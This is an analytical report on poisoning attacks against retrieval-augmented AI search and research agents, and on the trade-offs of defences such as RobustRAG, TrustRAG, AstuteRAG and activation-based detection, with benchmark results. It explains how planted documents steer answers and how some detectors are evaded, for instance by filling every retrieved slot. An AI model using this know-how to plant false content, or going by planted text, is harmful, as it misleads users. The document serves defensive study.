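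The simulation also assumes that the added words stay online long enough for the search engine to index them. Moderators might delete them first, and the researchers didn't measure how often that would happen. On the other hand, they put the words at the end of the text, where an agent is least likely to use them. The results are also uncertain because the writing model, GPT-4o mini, dates from 2024, and a newer model might be more likely to reject the added words.

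### What this implies for commercial agents

Zhang and colleagues put the same 176 questions to OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research and counted the sources cited in the finished reports. Gemini cited 5,157 sources, of which 623 (12.1 per cent) were user-written pages, an average of three or four per report. OpenAI's agent cited 748 sources, of which three (0.4 per cent) were user-written pages, fewer than one per 50 reports. The researchers did not attack any commercial product, since that would have meant publishing false text on the real web.

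Gemini also cited the same user-written pages repeatedly in all 11 topics. An attacker could therefore find pages to target, and the researchers conclude that Gemini is potentially vulnerable. The count doesn't show how Gemini would treat a planted recommendation. Zhu and colleagues' test offers a hint, since it exposed Gemini Deep Research and other systems to false documents. But their average isn't specific to Gemini, and their documents weren't short comments at the end of a forum thread.

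OpenAI's low figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because only the company can see whether the agent avoids user-written pages or reads them and cites something else. The models that failed in Shah and Ozgur's artificial web were also OpenAI's, but they ran without the finished product's search system and safeguards.

### What the companies have said and done

When Germain asked Google and OpenAI about his test, both said they knew of the problem and were working on it. DuckDuckGo admitted its mistake in posts on Reddit, according to The Western Journal. The company wrote that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", and that it had fixed the answer and would change how the feature handles similar situations.

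Google has also broadened its written definition of spam. In 2025, its search policies defined spam as content designed to deceive users or to manipulate Google's search systems into ranking it highly. The definition now also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) dates the change to 15 May 2026. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, presents it as part of Google's effort to police the problem after the BBC's investigation.

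Google's *Latest documentation updates* (2026) calls the new wording a clarification, and PPC Land agrees that it adds no new rules. If the old rules applied to AI answers in February, they did not stop Germain's page. The change makes Google's position clearer to people who sell this kind of manipulation, but it isn't evidence that Google has become better at detecting it.

Google applies the same penalties as it does for ordinary search spam. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results after an automated check or a human review. This should affect AI answers too, because Google says its AI search features retrieve pages through its core ranking systems. The rules seem best suited to stopping large operations, since they already forbid publishing masses of low-value pages to influence rankings and spreading them over several sites to hide the scale. They are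 less suited to stopping a single planted comment, because Google is unlikely to demote all of Reddit because of one user.

Ranking a false page lower also does little in a data void, where there may be no better page to take its place. Google would have to remove the page or give no AI answer. Search engines sometimes warn users that good results are scarce, but according to *LLMs grooming or data voids?* they do so inconsistently, and little is known about whether chatbots pass the warning on.

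## Defences and what they cost

An operator can defend a retrieval system at four points: when a document enters the store, when the retriever selects it, when the system combines it with other documents, and when the model uses it to answer. Each defence depends on assumptions, and most make the system slower, more expensive or less accurate even when nobody is attacking it.

An attacker who knows which defence is in use can design an adaptive attack, one meant to defeat that particular defence. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* that adaptive attacks have overturned the claims made for many earlier defences in AI security. A defence's results against non-adaptive attacks are therefore a best case.

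### Controlling what enters the store

An operator can keep false documents out by limiting who can write to the store or which websites the system searches. A program outside the model can enforce these limits, for instance by rejecting every page whose web address is not on an approved list, however persuasive the page is. This is useful because models often take little account of who published a document, as Lu and Zhang found with planted news. A web address is also harder to fake than a publisher's name in the text.

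An approved list protects the system only if the listed sources are accurate and attackers can't write to them. A hospital's own guidelines may meet both conditions, but attackers can edit Wikipedia. Knowing the list helps an attacker little unless a listed site accepts outside contributions. The main drawback is lost information. In the Cornell Tech count, excluding user-written pages would have removed about an eighth of the sources Gemini Deep Research cited.

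An operator can also add correct documents to compete with false ones. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this by adding five or 30 texts that supported the right answer to each targeted question. On Natural Questions, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62 per cent to 11 per cent with five extra texts and to 3 per cent with 30. For the stronger version of CorruptRAG, the rate fell from 88 per cent to 50 and 20 per cent respectively.

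The test conditions strongly favoured this method, which the researchers call a simple and effective layer of defence. GPT-4o mini wrote the extra texts, and each began with the exact question the attacker had targeted. To do the same, an operator would have to predict the attacker's questions or write texts for every question users might ask. The test does confirm that a poisoned document is much less dangerous when good documents match the question equally well.

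### Filtering what the retriever returns

Some defences try to detect planted documents among those retrieved. Zou and colleagues found perplexity too weak a signal, and it did no better in the 2025 benchmark. On Natural Questions, a perplexity filter changed the success rate of each attack designed to produce a chosen false answer by at most two percentage points. Genuine documents come from many sources and vary widely in style, so no single perplexity threshold separates them from planted ones. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that RAGuard, which retrieves more documents and checks the perplexity of each fragment, also has limited effect on technical text.

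Changing how the retriever scores documents can stop some attacks with almost no drawback. When the retriever multiplies two embedding vectors, a document can score high simply because its vector is long. Cosine similarity removes this advantage by dividing the product by the lengths of both vectors. Phantom, an attack meant to make a system refuse questions that contain a chosen phrase, succeeded 97 per cent of the time on Natural Questions with the plain product and never with cosine similarity. But PoisonedRAG succeeded 62 per cent of the time against a system that used cosine similarity.

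Another kind of filter looks at the pattern of retrieval scores. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested detectors that measure the gaps between the scores of the top five passages or how widely the scores vary. When a detector raised an alarm, the system declined to answer. They set the thresholds so that about 1 per cent of clean questions would trigger a false alarm, then counted how many of the answers containing the attacker's claim each detector caught:

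| Question set | Planted passages | Caught by score gap | Caught by score variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 32 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 1 of 92 | 1 of 92 |

A single planted passage probably stands out because it matches the question much better than the other four. When planted passages fill all five places, their scores are similar, so there is no gap to detect. PoisonedRAG was not adapted to the detectors in this test, but it defeated them simply by planting enough passages.

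TrustRAG groups the retrieved texts by the similarity of their embedding vectors and discards those that appear planted. The model then answers from its own knowledge and the remaining texts. In the 2025 benchmark, this filter often discarded all the retrieved texts even when every one was genuine, so the model had to answer from its own knowledge alone.

### Answering from each document separately

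Xiang and colleagues' defence, RobustRAG, keeps a false document from affecting how the model reads the genuine ones. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the system then combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, it can simply take a vote.

Suppose that eight documents about the World Cup final produce seven votes for Spain and one for Brazil. An attacker who replaces *m* documents can take at most *m* votes from the right answer and give at most *m* to a false one. The lead can therefore shrink by no more than 2*m*, and the right answer is certain to win if

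votes for the right answer − votes for the strongest false answer > 2*m*

Spain's lead is six, so it survives two replacements but not three:

| Documents replaced | Spain | Brazil | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | Spain wins |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | Spain wins |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Spain wins |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

The guarantee holds whatever the false documents contain, so an attacker can't overcome it by knowing how the defence works.

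Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who adds documents instead of replacing chosen ones. Adding *k′* documents can push only the *k′* lowest-ranked genuine documents out of the top-k. The right answer is safe if its lead among the remaining genuine documents is greater than *k′*. Suppose three added documents push out two votes for Spain and the only vote for Brazil. Spain then leads 5 to 0 among the genuine documents, and wins 5 to 3 even if all three added documents vote for Brazil. This condition can guarantee an answer that the 2*m* rule can't, because the attacker can't choose which genuine documents drop out.

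A simple vote doesn't work for open questions, because a program may treat "Spain" and "The Spanish team won" as different answers. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords:

1. The model answers from each document alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
2. A program extracts the keywords from each answer. It counts a keyword only once per answer, so repetition doesn't help.
3. The program discards every keyword whose count is below a threshold, μ = min(α*n*, β). Here *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and the operator chooses α and β.
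4. The same model answers the question again from the surviving keywords, without the documents.

With ten answers, α = 0.3 and β = 3, a keyword must appear in at least three answers. Two poisoned documents can't get "Brazil" past this threshold unless a genuine document also produces it.

To check whether an answer is safe, a program identifies the borderline keywords that *k′* added documents could push over the threshold. It has the model answer with every combination of these keywords and records the worst score. If there are more than 15, there are too many combinations to test and the program gives no guarantee. The check requires the correct answer and the genuine documents, so it can measure robustness on a test set but can't determine whether a live answer is safe.

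For longer answers, Xiang and colleagues combine the predictions word by word. The model reads each document separately, and they add up the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. Each document can contribute at most 1 to a word's total, which limits its influence. If the two highest totals are too close, the system uses the word the model would have chosen without any documents.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 per cent for the ordinary system. It could guarantee a right answer for 38 per cent of the questions. In tests, it cut the success rates of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent. These tests covered three models from 2023 or earlier and mostly assumed one malicious passage among ten.

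### When most of the documents are false

The vote protects the right answer only if useful genuine documents outnumber false ones. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and argue that even a person couldn't find the right answer from the documents alone if most of them were false. But standard tests often don't meet this condition. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that for most of their Natural Questions items, only one of the five retrieved texts supported the right answer. That gives the right answer a lead of at most one vote, which isn't enough to guarantee safety from a single added document. If planted texts fill all five places, the vote includes no genuine documents.

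Dahal and Xiong tested a version of keyword voting on Llama 3 8B and had a judge model decide whether each answer endorsed the false claim. With one planted passage, 23 per cent of the answers on Natural Questions did so, and with five planted passages 57 per cent did. On HotpotQA the rates were 38 and 71 per cent. (These figures leave out answers that the judge could not classify.)

Even with only one planted passage, keyword voting on HotpotQA brought no clear benefit over the undefended system, which endorsed the false claim 35 per cent of the time. This is probably because HotpotQA questions require facts from two documents. A genuine document read alone often doesn't contain enough to answer the question, whereas the planted one contains a complete answer. RobustRAG can reduce this problem by reading documents in small groups, but larger groups mean fewer votes. If all the documents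 are in one group, it becomes an ordinary retrieval system.

Reading ten documents separately takes eleven model calls, one for each document and one for the final answer, instead of a single call. The first ten can run at the same time, which limits the delay but not the total computation. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) proposes changing the model to use sparse attention, in which each token can draw on only part of the prompt. This could limit a false document's influence without a separate call for each document.

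### Comparing documents with memory

A model's memory can help when accurate documents don't outnumber false ones. AstuteRAG compares that memory with the retrieved documents by having the model first write down what it knows about the question, then merge this text with the documents and answer from the result. The method depends on the model's knowledge being correct and on the model giving it enough weight.

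The results depend heavily on the test. In the *PURPOSE* experiments, AstuteRAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from about half to between 5 and 13 per cent. In the 2025 benchmark, it lowered the rate on Natural Questions only from 62 to 58 per cent. The benchmark used the smaller GPT-4o mini, and nearly all five retrieved texts were planted, so a single remembered answer was outnumbered by copies of the false one.

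*Transparent Conflict Resolution* (TCR), which Ye and colleagues published in January 2026, gives the model three numerical signals instead of a written summary. The first measures whether the document is about the subject of the question, the second whether it is factually consistent, and the third how well the model could answer from memory. They trained one encoder to place statements about the same subject close together and another to separate statements that agree from those that contradict each other. A small network turns the signals into extra vectors at the start of the prompt.

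TCR adds only 0.3 per cent to the number of parameters, and the model runs at 94 per cent of its original speed. On Natural Questions, with one web page per question, Llama 3 8B answered 54.8 per cent of questions correctly with TCR and 51.2 per cent with AstuteRAG. On a larger Llama model, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points.

TCR's headline claim is a 29.3-point reduction in harmful overrides, but the evidence that it resists misleading documents is weaker than that suggests. The results table marks lower scores as better on this measure, yet lists 61.9 for TCR and 19.5 for an ordinary prompt on one question set with Llama 3 8B, which would make TCR worse. The label may be reversed, since elsewhere Ye and colleagues treat a fall in the score as harmful. But TCR's advantage would then be 42.4 points, so the table doesn't support the 29.3-point figure under either reading. The tests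 used conflicting and irrelevant documents, but didn't include an attacker who knew how TCR worked.

*ConflictRAG* (2026) looks for conflicts before the model writes its answer, starting with disagreements among the retrieved documents. A small classifier handles the easy cases and passes the others to a language model. This cut the cost of paid model calls by 62 per cent, and conflicts were detected with 90.8 per cent accuracy. The system then rates the sources' credibility with TOPSIS, a standard method that ranks options by their distance from an ideal best and worst case. It was 5.3 to 6.1 per cent more accurate than the strongest competing system, but an attacker may be able to imitate the features of a credible source.

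### When memory is out of date or missing

A defence that favours the model's memory over documents can reject a true correction. In TCR, the model replaced its remembered answer with the document's about 42 per cent of the time when its score for answering from memory was below 0.3, but 4 per cent when the score was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues suggest using the remembered answer when the score is above 0.7. Under that rule, a model confident in its outdated answer that Argentina holds the World Cup would probably reject both the true report of Spain's win and the false page about Brazil. The token-probability correction in *ClashEval* has the same weakness.

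FLARE retrieves documents only when the model is unsure of its first answer. In the 2025 benchmark, it was highly resistant to poisoning because it often retrieved nothing. But a model that is confident in outdated knowledge would never retrieve the document that could correct it.

CorruptRAG exploits this weakness by presenting the correct answer as out of date. AstuteRAG reduced the stronger version's success rate on HotpotQA only from 99 to 97 per cent. If the model learned nothing about the subject in training, as in a data void, it has no answer to compare with the document. Asking it to write from memory may then add an invented answer to the prompt.

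### Detecting poisoning from the model's activations

Some detectors examine the model's internal state instead of its documents. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, recorded activations at the last token of the prompt in every layer. They collected examples in which the model had read accurate text and answered correctly, and others in which it had read planted text and given the attacker's answer. They then trained a small network to place examples of the same kind close together by reducing the loss

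L = max(distance(*a*, *p*) − distance(*a*, *n*) + margin, 0)

Here *a* and *p* are examples of the same kind and *n* is one of the other kind. The loss is zero when the distance from *a* to *n* exceeds the distance from *a* to *p* by at least the margin. The detector gives a new response the label of the closest of 100 labelled examples.

Across five models and three question sets, RevPRAG caught 97.0 to 99.9 per cent of the poisoned responses and wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7.0 per cent of the correct ones. Unlike the score detectors, it worked about as well when one of the five texts was planted as when all five were. Each check took about two thousandths of a second.

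False alarms could still be a serious problem, because most answers in ordinary use are probably not poisoned. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, and the detector catches 98 per cent of poisoned answers but also flags 1 per cent of clean ones. Among 100,000 answers, it would flag 98 of the 100 poisoned ones and 999 clean ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

It is also unclear what RevPRAG detects. RoBERTa, a text classifier with no access to the model's activations, caught 95 to 98 per cent of the attacks on Llama 3 8B, with a false alarm rate of 2 to 7 per cent. Much of the signal was therefore in the planted texts. A detector trained on such texts might miss a falsehood written in a different style, or flag a true document that contradicts the model's memory.

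RevPRAG detected texts from three kinds of attack, none of which were designed to evade it. Tan, Luan and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their code may lead to adaptive attacks, and suggest responding by adding more information to the detector. The method also needs the model's activations, which a company can get from its own model but customers usually can't. It flags poisoned answers but doesn't replace them with better ones.

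### Seven defences under the same attacks

Defences are hard to compare when each study uses its own questions and models. The 2025 benchmark ran 13 attacks against seven defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions. Seven of the attacks, including two that use prompt injection, are designed to produce a chosen false answer. The other six are designed to make the system refuse to answer. For each type of attack, Zhang, Xin and colleagues used 100 questions for which the system had not given the attacker's chosen reply before the attack. GPT-4o mini both wrote and judged the answers.

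The retriever almost never selected Phantom's planted texts, so the Phantom results also help estimate how much each defence reduces performance without an effective attack. The table shows the results on Natural Questions. InstructRAG, the only defence not yet described, asks the model to explain how the documents support its answer and to use its own knowledge if they seem unhelpful.

| Defence | Success of the seven false-answer attacks | Accuracy under those attacks | Accuracy when Phantom's texts were not retrieved |
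|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51–97% | 1–33% | 99% |
| Rewording the question | 60–96% | 0–27% | 69% |
| Perplexity filter | 50–98% | 0–34% | 96% |
| Vector-length filter | 50–97% | 0–34% | 96% |
| InstructRAG | 36–62% | 37–57% | 98% |
| AstuteRAG | 33–69% | 23–48% | 95% |
| RobustRAG | 23–31% | 39–46% | 84% |
| TrustRAG | 3–6% | 68–72% | 82% |

Apart from rewording, the defences that prevented the most attacks also reduced accuracy the most when there was no attack. Rewording reduced it even more and prevented almost no attacks. TrustRAG lost more accuracy on other question sets. In the Phantom test, its accuracy was 38 points below the undefended system's on HotpotQA and 28 points below on MS-MARCO. These are rough estimates because the Phantom questions contained the attacker's chosen phrases.

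Zhang, Xin and colleagues conclude that current defences don't provide robust protection. They found that filters rarely recognised well-written falsehoods, and that changes to prompts or procedures worked much better against forced refusals than against false answers. AstuteRAG and InstructRAG, for example, nearly eliminated one refusal attack that had succeeded 87 per cent of the time. TrustRAG stopped most attacks of both types but reduced accuracy too much.

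Their discussion understates how well RobustRAG resisted attack. They write that attacks on InstructRAG and RobustRAG still succeeded more than half the time in most cases, but their table gives a success rate of 23 to 31 per cent against RobustRAG on Natural Questions. Voting alone can't explain this resistance, because nearly all the retrieved texts were planted. The final step probably helps, since the model reads only keywords and may draw on its memory to choose among them.

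Choosing a different model was not a dependable defence either. The researchers describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, as markedly more resistant than the other nine models they tested, and injected instructions did succeed less often against it (65 per cent of the time in the simpler version of the attack, compared with 83 to 94 per cent for the others). But black-box PoisonedRAG, which plants only a false claim, succeeded about as often against it as against GPT-4o (56 and 54 per cent).

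### Errors that a defence introduces

The attack success rate gives only the total number of false answers, so it can hide new errors that a defence causes. Dahal and Xiong answered each question with and without planted passages, and with and without the defence. They then calculated

net reduction = attacks prevented − false answers introduced

With one planted passage on HotpotQA, the tested version of TrustRAG prevented 20 false answers in 100 but introduced 20 others. Any response that contained the false answer was counted as false. Reading the responses confirmed 16 of the prevented attacks but only six of the new errors. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

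TrustRAG looked much better when scored by endorsement. By the judge's count, false endorsements fell from 35 to 11 in 100. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG did slightly worse than keyword voting under the looser rule (46 false answers against 42) but better when scored by endorsement (7 against 20). The judge agreed with human reviewers in 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a definite verdict, but its verdict was uncertain in another 26.

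A low endorsement rate can also come from vague answers. The judge couldn't tell whether TrustRAG's answer was right for 147 of 200 clean questions from HotpotQA and 139 of 200 from Natural Questions. Dahal and Xiong therefore leave open how much useful accuracy the defence preserves.

The easiest defence they tried was telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, but this raised false endorsements from 35 to 61 in 100 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Kanaan and colleagues had found that a forewarning reduced harmful actions in most models, so the effect of a warning seems to depend on the model and the task.

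### Attackers who respond to the defence

Of these results, only RobustRAG's guarantee covers an attacker who fully knows the defence, and it applies only to some questions and a limited number of false documents. The 2025 benchmark used published attacks, and Dahal and Xiong used PoisonedRAG without adapting it to each defence. The low success rates of attacks on TrustRAG in the benchmark could therefore rise if an attacker designed documents to get past its filter.

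Two other studies from 2026 come closer to testing a determined attacker. The attacker in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* gained little by adapting to each update of the defence, though the agents knew its earlier methods. The attack in *PURPOSE* targets the comparison with memory that AstuteRAG relies on. With all five models, it succeeded against AstuteRAG more often than PoisonedRAG did.
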